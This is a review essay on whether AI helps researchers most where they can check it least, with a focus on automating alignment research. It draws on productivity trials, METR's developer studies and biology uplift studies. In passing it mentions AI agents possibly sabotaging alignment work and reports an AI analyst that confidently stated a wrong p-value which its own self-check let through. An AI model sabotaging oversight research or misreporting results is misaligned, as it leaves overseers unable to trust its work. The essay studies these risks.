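# Does AI help researchers most where they can check it least? Uplift, verification and the automation of alignment research

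## What does it mean to rely on AI most where you can check it least?

AI systems that search the literature, write code and analyse data may save a researcher the most effort in a field she does not know, which is also where she is worst at spotting their mistakes. Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, followed 15 academics who each worked across two disciplines, and named this pattern the "expertise paradox". Participants valued AI most in the discipline they knew less well. One, a computer scientist new to virology, admitted to being "not a good verifier of the area". The study recorded how helpful participants found the AI but did not establish whether its answers were right.

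The problem is especially relevant to alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. A leading plan is for AI agents to do more of this work as they improve, and eventually most of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* and doubt that it is safe, even if the agents don't try to sabotage anything. If the plan were followed, people would routinely accept research they could not have done themselves.

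### A statistical analysis in an unfamiliar method

An alignment researcher might write 20 test scenarios that tempt an AI agent to break a rule, run the agent 20 times through each, and find that it breaks the rule in 48% of the 400 runs. Her team had agreed to count anything under 55% as progress, so she needs to know how much chance could have affected the figure. Because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, the analysis needs a hierarchical model, which treats runs as grouped within scenarios. She never learned to build one, so she asks an AI system. A few minutes later she has working code, a chart and a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 53%.

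Suppose the AI treated the 400 runs as 400 independent pieces of evidence. The average would still be right, but the interval would be about three times too narrow. The example is invented, but its numbers come from a simulation in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), which found a standard error of 0.025 when pooling all the runs and 0.073 when accounting for the grouping. The correct interval runs from roughly 34% to 63%, so the team cannot yet say that it has made progress. Running the agent more often would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 scenarios. Knowing that a correction exists might not help her either, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual correction for grouped questions also fails on small test sets, and favours a Bayesian model with the groups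 built in.

*Grading the Grader* (2026) documents a real case in which an AI data analyst made an error that was not apparent from its output. It used a one-sided test where the question called for a two-sided one, so it reported a p-value of 0.006 instead of 0.012, and it added a confident sentence interpreting the result. The code ran without errors and passed the system's own inspection step, which checked only whether the code ran.

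*Uplift* here means how much better or faster a person does a task with AI than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI safety institute applied the word to the help that bad actors might get from AI, and OpenAI applied it to improvements from one model version to the next. *Familiarity* is how well a person knows the kind of task. *Verification* means finding out whether an AI's output is right before acting on it, and the *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a given checker catches.

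The researcher can check the analysis without reading it line by line. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. The researcher could, for instance, give the AI ten problems of the same type with known answers and count its mistakes. This would give her an estimate of the AI's error rate, but she still wouldn't know whether this interval is wrong.

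*Reliance* means acting on an AI's output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that reliance is a behaviour, distinct from trust. For example, a person in a hurry may use an analysis she doesn't fully trust. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting right output. A good result doesn't prove good judgement, because someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well without telling right output from wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore reserves "appropriate" for people who can tell the difference and act on it.

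### Four links

The claim that people rely on AI most where they can check it least, and that this is dangerous, contains four separate claims:

1. Uplift rises as familiarity falls. This could fail if a person must already know a field to ask a useful question in it.
2. The detection rate falls as familiarity falls. This could fail if the errors have symptoms that anyone can see, such as a crash or a citation to a paper that does not exist.
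3. People rely on AI more in unfamiliar fields. This could fail if people who feel out of their depth ask a colleague or leave the task alone.
4. The errors that slip through matter. This could fail if somebody downstream catches them, or if a mistake costs little.

Each link needs its own evidence. A trial that times people with and without AI provides evidence about the first link but not the second. If the first two hold and the third does not, careful people decline AI's help, and the result is lost time.

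Alignment research differs from most other work at the fourth link. Other sciences also accept wrong results, but later experiments or the behaviour of real systems usually expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't safely rely on this kind of correction. The researcher's interval may end up in an overall safety assessment, a judgement from all the available evidence of how likely a new AI system is to be dangerous. If that judgement is too optimistic, the first sign of the error may be the behaviour of a dangerous system already in use.

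### Unfamiliar to whom?

"Less familiar" can describe a novice compared with an expert on the same task, or one person's unfamiliar tasks compared with her familiar ones. Evidence about the first comparison does not automatically apply to the second, because a novice lacks general research habits as well as particular knowledge. The researcher in the example has those habits. She knows that small samples mislead, and she probably knows whom to ask. Hayati and colleagues make the same point about their participants, who were experts entering a neighbouring field.

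A formal model in *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares people of different ability. In the model, more able people benefit less from AI on tasks that it does reliably, but they benefit more on tasks where it is unreliable, because they recognise its errors. The software trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) allows a comparison by familiarity with the task instead. Its developers were all experienced, but their prior exposure to each task varied, and the trial recorded it.

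A task can also be unfamiliar to one person or to everyone. Textbooks cover hierarchical models, and a statistician could find the mistake in the interval within minutes. Nobody can be as sure what to infer from 20 scenarios about a much more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues call a task hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed, and they add a relative version for tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot. Experimenters mostly have to use tasks of the relative kind, because an expert can supply the answer key. It is a further assumption that their findings hold for tasks where no such key exists.

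What is new to the person may be routine for the AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) measures novelty as the share of a task's decisions that the AI cannot predict from what it already knows, and treats ease of checking as a separate dimension. So there is no general reason to expect the AI to make more mistakes just because its user knows less, and the only problem may be that the user is less able to check its work.

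### How many errors get through

Write *e* for the AI's error rate and *d* for the detection rate. Suppose the person rejects every wrong output that she detects and accepts everything else. She then accepts a share 1 − *ed* of all outputs, of which *e*(1 − *d*) are wrong. The undetected error rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*).

The numbers in the following table are invented. The hours with AI include checking the output and redoing whatever the person rejects.

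| | Familiar task | Unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Hours without AI | 10 | 40 |
| Hours with AI | 9 | 8 |
| AI error rate (*e*) | 20% | 20% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 90% | 30% |
| Undetected error rate | 2.4% | 14.9% |

The AI is equally good at both tasks, but the work the person accepts is wrong six times as often on the unfamiliar one. Her overall error rate therefore depends on how much of the accepted work comes from each task. If 80% comes from unfamiliar tasks, 12.4% of everything she accepts is wrong, compared with 4.9% if only 20% does.

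Better AI does help, but if detection stays at 30%, the AI's error rate on the unfamiliar task would have to fall from 20% to about 3.4% for accepted work to be as sound as it is on the familiar task.

An error rate of 20% is plausible for hard data analysis. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) counted "silent errors", cases where the code runs and the result looks normal but is wrong. Across three benchmarks, silent errors made up 41.8% of one agent's substantive results, and 28.1% for an agent they had designed to expose such mistakes. Benchmarks are made up of difficult problems, so the error rate may be lower for everyday requests.

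The formula also assumes that the person never rejects correct work. Being suspicious of every output can't replace the ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones, because rejecting correct work raises the undetected error rate. If she also wrongly rejects a fifth of the correct outputs on the unfamiliar task, that rate rises from 14.9% to 17.9%, since she accepts fewer correct outputs but just as many wrong ones.

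### Compared with working alone

The 14.9% and 2.4% rates come from different tasks, and the researcher isn't choosing between those tasks. She is choosing between the AI's analysis and her own after forty hours with a textbook, and hers may well be wrong too. Mistakes are common even in published work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites an estimate that about a quarter of articles in fields that require authors to share data and code contain non-trivial coding errors. Presumably most of the researchers who made those errors were working in fields they knew.

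*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who redoes the task herself when she detects an error, and is then as likely to succeed as if she had never used AI. If her own error rate is *u*, the share of finished tasks that are wrong is *e*(1 − *d*) + *edu*. This is smaller than *u* exactly when *u* is larger than *e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*), which is the undetected error rate again. Using AI therefore means fewer errors if the person's own error rate is above the undetected error rate, and more if it is below.

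On the unfamiliar task, delegating to AI reduces errors only if the researcher's own error rate is above 14.9%. If she would go wrong 30% of the time on her own, delegating cuts that to 15.8%, in a fifth of the time. If she would go wrong only 10% of the time, delegating raises it to 14.6%. On the familiar task the threshold is 2.4%, so an expert who errs 1% of the time does slightly worse work by delegating. AI can therefore improve a person's work most in the field where she is least able to check it. Not knowing a method lowers her detection rate and raises her own error rate, and whether delegating improves her work depends on which changes more.

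But if she would never have attempted the analysis without AI, she would have had no analysis or asked the statistician for one. In that case, the AI's errors don't replace errors she would have made herself.

When using AI is faster but leaves more errors, the choice depends on how many hours an error would take to put right. Under the rule in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a researcher divides the time saved per task by the additional errors per task, and uses AI only if an error would take less time to put right than the result. The researcher with a 10% error rate saves 32 hours per task and adds 4.6 errors per hundred tasks, so AI is worth using as long as an undetected error would take less than about 700 hours to put right. For the expert on the familiar task, who saves one hour per task and adds 1.2 errors per hundred, the limit is about 85 hours. Large time savings can justify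 many errors, so a sensible person may rely on AI most where she is worst at checking it. The rule fails when an error contributes to the release of a dangerous system, because no plausible number of saved hours could make up for that. In such cases, AI has to leave fewer errors than unaided work, however much time it saves.

The obvious remedy is to check more carefully, but the time this takes also depends on how well the researcher knows the subject. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that AI is worth using even when people review every output, provided that checking takes much less work than producing the output, as in copying fields out of documents, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. For a researcher who would have to learn hierarchical modelling first, checking may take most of the forty hours.

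In Lijo's model of checking, the checker knows the AI's error rate and minimises total time. Suppose 20% of the AI's drafts contain an error, which takes up ten hours if missed and ten minutes if caught. If she needs five minutes on average to find an error, she should check each draft for about 16 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts will go out wrong. If she needs 50 minutes because she has to look up every step, she should check for 43 minutes, and 8.5% will go out wrong. If she needs more than roughly two hours, checking no longer saves time and she should pass on every draft unchecked.

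That calculation assumes she bears the consequences of an error she misses. In practice someone else often bears them, and Huang and colleagues find that workers in this position can rationally delegate too much and check too little, even without bias or misplaced trust. A very small difference in the ability to verify can be enough to make a worker pass on the AI's output unread instead of checking it.

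## Do less experienced people gain more from AI?

The claim that uplift rises as familiarity falls has more evidence than the other three links. Most of it comes from trials that gave people of different skill levels the same task. In many trials the least skilled people gained the most, but in some they gained less than others or did worse with AI than without it. The usual explanation is that beginners gain more than experts when AI's output is reliably good, and experts gain more when users have to judge the output. This fits the results fairly well, but hardly any trials test it directly.

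### Trials in which weaker workers gained more

The best-known result comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant. According to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, with gains of 30–34% for novice and lower-skilled agents and hardly any for the most experienced. The assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations, as Dang and Nguyen point out in *Verified, not generated* (2026), so it was in effect passing those agents' habits on to beginners.

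Studies of writing and programming found similar results. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to college-educated professionals. Those with ChatGPT finished faster and wrote better, and the weaker writers gained most. Cui and colleagues ran field experiments at three large firms, where a coding assistant raised the number of tasks developers completed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the less experienced developers gained most. A review, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (2024), called this pattern an "inverse skill-bias", in contrast to earlier workplace technology, which had mostly favoured educated workers. These studies all used models from before 2025, so their effect sizes are now mainly of historical interest.

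*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of the early trials, which involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. About half of the consultants worked through 18 steps of developing and marketing a new shoe, a task the researchers had picked because GPT-4 did it well. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also received a short course in prompting averaged 5.9.

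Everyone had first done a similar task without AI, and the researchers used the scores to divide the AI users into a stronger and a weaker half. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the result: the weaker half improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%. (Other papers, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* among them, quote 43% and 17%, the figures from the 2023 working paper.)

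Those percentages compare AI users with their own earlier scores, not with the scores of similarly skilled consultants who had no AI. People who do badly on one task have often been unlucky as well as unskilled, so they tend to do better on the next one whatever tools they have. Across the whole experiment, consultants who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, given the same access to AI. AI may have caused much of the narrowing of the gap, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. So the trial is strong evidence that GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it helped the low scorers more. The low scorers were also weak only by the standards of a firm that hires about 1% of its applicants.

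*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* reports a newer randomised experiment comparing people with more and less education. AI improved both groups' performance and helped the less educated more, but on average they still did worse than the more educated.

### Ceiling effects and copied answers

AI can narrow the gap between a weaker and a stronger performer even if the weaker one doesn't use it well. Suppose two consultants would score 4 and 5.5 on their own, but both copy an AI answer that scores 6. The weaker one gains 2 points and the stronger one gains 0.5, because each gains the difference between the AI's score and their own.

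By the same arithmetic, somebody who would have scored 7 loses a point by copying. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of law examinations with a somewhat similar result (Choi and Schwarcz, 2024), in which the weakest students benefited enormously from AI and the strongest did worse with it.

Ceiling effects add to this. People near the top of a scale have little room to move up, either because the scale stops there or because the help on offer contains nothing they lack. A customer-service agent who already knows the answer to nearly every question can't resolve many more when AI supplies the answers. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, gives room for improvement as one reason why less expert people gain more, and suggests that AI also fits badly into experts' settled routines. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba,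 found that AI did disrupt the workflow of the top-performing customer-service agents.

Reporting gains as percentages exaggerates the pattern a little further, because one extra point is a 25% improvement on a score of 4 but only a 20% improvement on a score of 5.

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments and warned that novices' gains on simple tasks may reflect "passive pasting", where people submit the AI's text unchanged. It classed a task as complex if it scored high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context the worker needs. Novices tended to gain more than experienced people on simple tasks, but the evidence on complex tasks was mixed. Over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks. Research work is complex by this definition, so the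 literature as a whole probably overstates how much AI narrows the gap between novices and experienced people in research.

The novices' gains are still real. A person who hands in better work has experienced uplift in the sense used here, even if she pasted in the AI's answer. But her gain then depends on how good that answer was, which she may not have known.

### Trials in which weaker workers gained less or lost

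Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI business mentor. On average it made no difference, but owners who had been doing well did better with it and those who had been doing badly did worse. Dang and Nguyen report that the researchers traced this to which advice the owners chose to act on, since both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice.

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI lets people do a job from another profession. The experiment took place at IG, a British financial trading company whose web analysts write investing articles for its site. It compared 12 of these analysts with 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists. Each participant planned an article and then wrote it, some with the company's own AI tool and some without.

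AI evened out the groups' planning but not their writing. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that analysts planned clearly better articles than marketing and technology specialists when nobody had AI, and that the difference disappeared when everybody had it. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that with AI the analysts' articles averaged 3.96 out of 5, the marketing specialists' 3.92 and the technology specialists' 3.42, about 13% lower. AI saved all three groups a great deal of time, cutting the writing from 87 minutes to 22.

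The 13% gap is between groups that all had AI, so it shows where people finished but not who gained most. The technology specialists could have gained the most and still come last. The sample was also small, with only 12 analysts. These are reasons for caution about the result, which is often quoted as a limit on what AI can do for novices.

The interviews may be more informative than the scores. Candelon and Bojinov report that the technology specialists often made the AI's text worse by editing it. They took out "marketing spin" whose use they did not recognise, cut articles below the length that search engines favour, and removed the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" They relied on the AI too little because they did not know the field, and the same ignorance would have made them miss a real mistake.

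The other well-known exception is the second half of the consulting trial. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 373 consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The correct answer depended on details in notes from staff interviews, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose correctly, and the share was 19 percentage points lower on average among those who used it.

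This case shows that people who know a field can still miss AI's mistakes in it. It is sometimes read as evidence about novices instead. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, for instance, attributes the failure to consultants who lacked the domain expertise to detect the errors. But the task was a consulting case of a kind that the firm uses in job interviews, and the original paper describes the consultants as working within their domain of expertise. The paper also doesn't break down the AI's effect by skill. Consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to choose correctly, but that figure combines people with and without AI, so it doesn't show that AI misled newcomers more.

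The case was a single task designed to make a 2023 model fail, and later models may well solve it. It is weak evidence of how often AI misleads people today.

### Biology: novices with AI, experts without it

Newer models give novices much larger gains on difficult questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of biology problems. Some had only the internet, while others also had several AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy slightly more than tripled.

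The researchers also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. All the scores are low partly because a response counted only if it identified every correct statement in a list of four to ten.

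The study shows that AI can help novices outperform unaided experts on a written test, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It doesn't show whether novices gain more from AI than experts do, because no experts used it. Experts might have gained just as much, or more.

The AI models alone often scored even higher than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice as much as novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the models scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices lost some of the models' accuracy, whether by asking poor questions, choosing the wrong model's answer or overruling a right one. The main exception was a general test called Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, some participants had found questions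 from that test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

The result was different for practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the trial had no expert group either. But it is a reason not to infer practical uplift from written answers. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out each step, and the AI can help with a problem only after the person has noticed and described it.

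### When does the advantage reverse?

The two kinds of result differ in what Dang and Nguyen call the *judgement burden*, the expertise and effort a person must supply to separate usable AI output from unusable output. In customer support and professional writing, the output was reliably good and the burden was light. The Kenyan business owners had to sort good output from bad themselves. An earlier paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), had similarly argued that less experienced workers might suffer more from bad output because they need longer to find and correct errors.

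The formula from Huang and colleagues' model, *e*(1 − *d*) + *edu*, makes the explanation precise. Suppose a novice goes wrong 40% of the time on her own and catches 10% of the AI's errors, while an expert goes wrong 20% of the time and catches 90%. With these invented numbers, the formula gives the following error rates for finished work.

| | Without AI | AI wrong 5% of the time | AI wrong 30% of the time | AI wrong 50% of the time |
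|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40% | 4.7% | 28.2% | 47% |
| Expert | 20% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 14% |

Only the AI's error rate differs between the columns. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the novice's error rate falls by 35 points and the expert's by 19, so AI narrows the gap between them. At 30%, they gain about equally. At 50%, the novice would do better on her own but the expert still benefits, which is the Kenyan pattern.

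In the first column with AI, the gap between the two people shrinks from 20 points to about 3, but the novice's work goes from being wrong twice as often as the expert's to more than three times as often. This rise in the ratio is easy to miss in the levelling trials. Both people make far fewer errors with AI, but a reader who receives work from each has more reason than before to care who checked it.

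Novices in the biology study gained a lot from AI even though it was wrong about half the time on some of the tests. This fits the model, because they were wrong about 95% of the time without AI and could improve their scores by copying its answers. The Kenyan owners already had running businesses, and carrying on as before was probably better than following poor advice. "AI levels where it is reliable" should therefore read "AI levels where it is more reliable than the weaker person would be alone", a standard that is much easier to meet on hard problems.

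There is little direct evidence. A good test would vary the AI's reliability within one trial and measure the effect on strong and weak users separately. The consulting trial did vary reliability, but its breakdown by skill covers only the tasks that GPT-4 did well. The Kenyan and call-centre studies are hard to compare because they differ in country, job, outcome and AI system. Cho and colleagues, whose model also has experts gaining more where AI is unreliable, say only that the harm is "potentially larger" for less experienced people.

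Dang and Nguyen tried to test the idea by removing the burden of judging AI output. In one half of a first-year economics course, students received AI-generated podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides that a teaching assistant had checked and corrected. The other half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Marks in the half with the materials were 2.34 points out of 50 higher than the earlier results would predict, and about three-quarters of the gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students. This is what the explanation predicts when somebody else does the judging. But no students received unchecked materials, and Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that weaker students might have gained just as much from any extra study material.

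In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with or without AI. People gained more from AI if they were better at getting useful output from it, filtering that output and verifying it. Their grades and prior knowledge did not predict their gains. If that holds more widely, "less experienced" is too coarse a category, because a careful newcomer could do better than a knowledgeable person who accepts whatever the AI produces. The finding may hold less well where filtering requires facts that only a specialist knows, as it did for the technology specialists at IG.

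The finding that less experienced people gain more from AI looks solid for tasks where the AI's answer is good enough to use as it stands, and the range of such tasks has grown with every generation of models. It is plausible that more experienced people gain more when the user must judge the answer, but the evidence comes from only a few studies, of which the Kenyan one is the clearest.

### Faster and better work can contain more errors

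Most of these trials measured speed, output or average quality, all of which can improve even as people accept more wrong answers.

*AI and the future of work*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a pilot study of 500 people recruited online. The institute gave some of them a model from early 2025 and set four workplace tasks that needed no specialist knowledge. People with AI scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute, a typical measure of productivity. They gained nothing measurable on an open-ended planning task. On a task that involved explaining information to others, points per minute doubled although quality did not improve, because people finished 42% sooner. As the institute notes, the measure assumes that a score of 10 in five minutes is as good as a score of 20 in ten. That may be fair for routine correspondence, but it is a bad assumption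 for a statistical analysis, where two half-right answers are worth less than one right one. The study reports no breakdown by skill.

The case that GPT-4 got wrong shows how much such a measure can hide. The first three rows of this table come from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and the last two follow from them by division.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
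| Average minutes taken | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Coherence, as graded from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Correct recommendations per hour | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Wrong recommendations per hour | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

AI did not reduce the number of correct recommendations consultants produced per hour, because their gain in speed almost exactly offset their loss of accuracy. But they produced two to four times as many wrong recommendations per hour. The prompting course had slightly improved results on the shoe task, but here the consultants who took it were less accurate than those who used AI without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

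Average quality was also a poor guide to whether a recommendation was correct. People who did not know which brand was the right choice graded the recommendations for coherence, and AI raised the grades of right and wrong recommendations alike. After adjustment for other differences, a wrong recommendation written with AI scored roughly 7, and a correct one written without AI scored about 6. A manager choosing between them by the quality of the writing would tend to pick the wrong one.

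Even a count of finished jobs can mislead if nobody checks what happens afterwards. In the Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action*, AI shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings of them, but it did not reduce the number of customers who got in touch again within three days.

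## Does the same person gain more on unfamiliar tasks?

The same person probably gains more from AI on unfamiliar tasks, as long as she still knows what a good result would look like. Comparisons between novices and experts can't settle this, because they involve different people. The best evidence is a randomised trial that recorded how familiar each task was to the person doing it, but it supports the claim only weakly. Data on how people use coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with little supervision) are partly evidence against it.

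### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 issues, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family.

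The developers took 19% longer to complete issues with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings show that with AI the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to prompt the AI, wait for it and review its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one developer spent at least an hour on an attempt that was then discarded. Someone who already knows how to do a task has little time to save, so checking and redoing the AI's work can easily take longer than the time it saves.

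The models in the trial were far weaker than today's, so the 19% figure is out of date. The gap between how much people thought AI helped and its measured effect still matters, because much of the evidence about AI and unfamiliar work comes from people's own reports.

### The breakdown by familiarity

For roughly the second half of the issues, METR also asked developers to rate their previous exposure to that type of task from 1 (had never done anything like it) to 5 (expert). METR counted ratings of 1 to 3 as low and 4 or 5 as high, because this cutoff divided the issues about evenly. AI slowed developers more on issues with high exposure ratings. It also slowed them more on issues they could complete largely from memory than on those where they needed documentation.

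METR calls this "moderate evidence". It examined 21 possible influences on the slowdown, including familiarity, and warns that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about any of them.

METR randomised access to AI but could not randomise familiarity, so unfamiliar issues may differ from familiar ones in other ways. One developer estimated that a first attempt at Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves work to a project, would have taken three more hours without AI. But the public internet has many examples of Git hooks, so an AI model's training data covers them well. Familiar issues often depended on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd cases the code had to keep supporting for older data. AI may therefore have helped more on unfamiliar issues because they were easier for the AI. A specialist's familiar work is often work that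 few other people do, which tends to make it harder for AI.

The breakdown also doesn't strictly compare each developer with themselves, because METR's statistical model pools everyone's issues and adjusts for how long each issue would probably take, but not for who did it. If the developers who gave themselves high ratings were also the ones AI slowed most, the same difference would appear even if nobody gained more on unfamiliar work.

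However, the range of familiarity was narrow. Even the least familiar issue belonged to a project the developer had usually worked on for years. A programmer new to both the task and the project might have gained much more, and the researchers say their results are consistent with large savings in unfamiliar code.

The developers' forecasts provide some further support. The more time they expected AI to save on an issue, the less it slowed them down, and it did not slow them down where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. Although they were wrong about how much AI helped, they had a fair idea of which issues it suited.

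### Tasks that people refuse to do without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. The data cover more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18% for those ten and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new recruits.

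In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Other people declined to take part, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

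Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI cuts that time by 10%. She also has two tasks that each take twenty hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, a saving of about two-thirds. If she submits only the eight short tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%, which is accurate for those tasks but leaves out the two where AI helped most.

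If people withhold mainly unfamiliar tasks, such an experiment will also understate the difference between familiar and unfamiliar work. The withheld tasks may not be mainly unfamiliar, because a familiar task can take twenty hours if it is tedious. But the developers in the first trial had a fair idea of which tasks AI suited, so the tasks that they and others later withheld probably included many with large time savings.

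*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% across the remaining tasks, with 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. These numbers are rough. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it seemed to widen the gap, and did not estimate the uncertainty. The split also partly separates long tasks from short ones, since AI can't save an hour on a task that takes forty minutes.

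TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the overall speed-up to about 20%. This is a useful illustration, but nobody can infer what the missing tasks were from the ones developers submitted. If many of them were like the task that AI shortened from twenty hours to two, even 20% would be much too low.

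One solution is to give everybody the same task, so that nobody can withhold it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot had no group without AI, and a single task can't show whether one person gains more on some tasks than on others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't show this either, because it concerns the speed of a whole company.

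### Work that would not otherwise have happened

Surveys can cover the tasks these experiments miss. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed an anonymous survey at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. In 74 substantive answers about the main value of coding agents, technical staff mentioned work in unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies about as often as faster work on their usual tasks (30% and 31%). Of a further 44 answers about work from the past month that respondents would not have done without the agent, 36% concerned something unfamiliar. One person had fixed a bug "despite having no prior knowledge of that codebase". Only one respondent said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly.

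These percentages measure how often respondents mentioned unfamiliar work, not how much AI helped with it. The respondents also worked for a company that sells AI coding tools. Their estimate of time saved, a median of ten hours a week, is especially suspect after METR's trial. Their account of where agents help is more credible, because METR's developers were reasonably good at judging this. It also agrees with what Hayati and colleagues heard from academics working across two disciplines.

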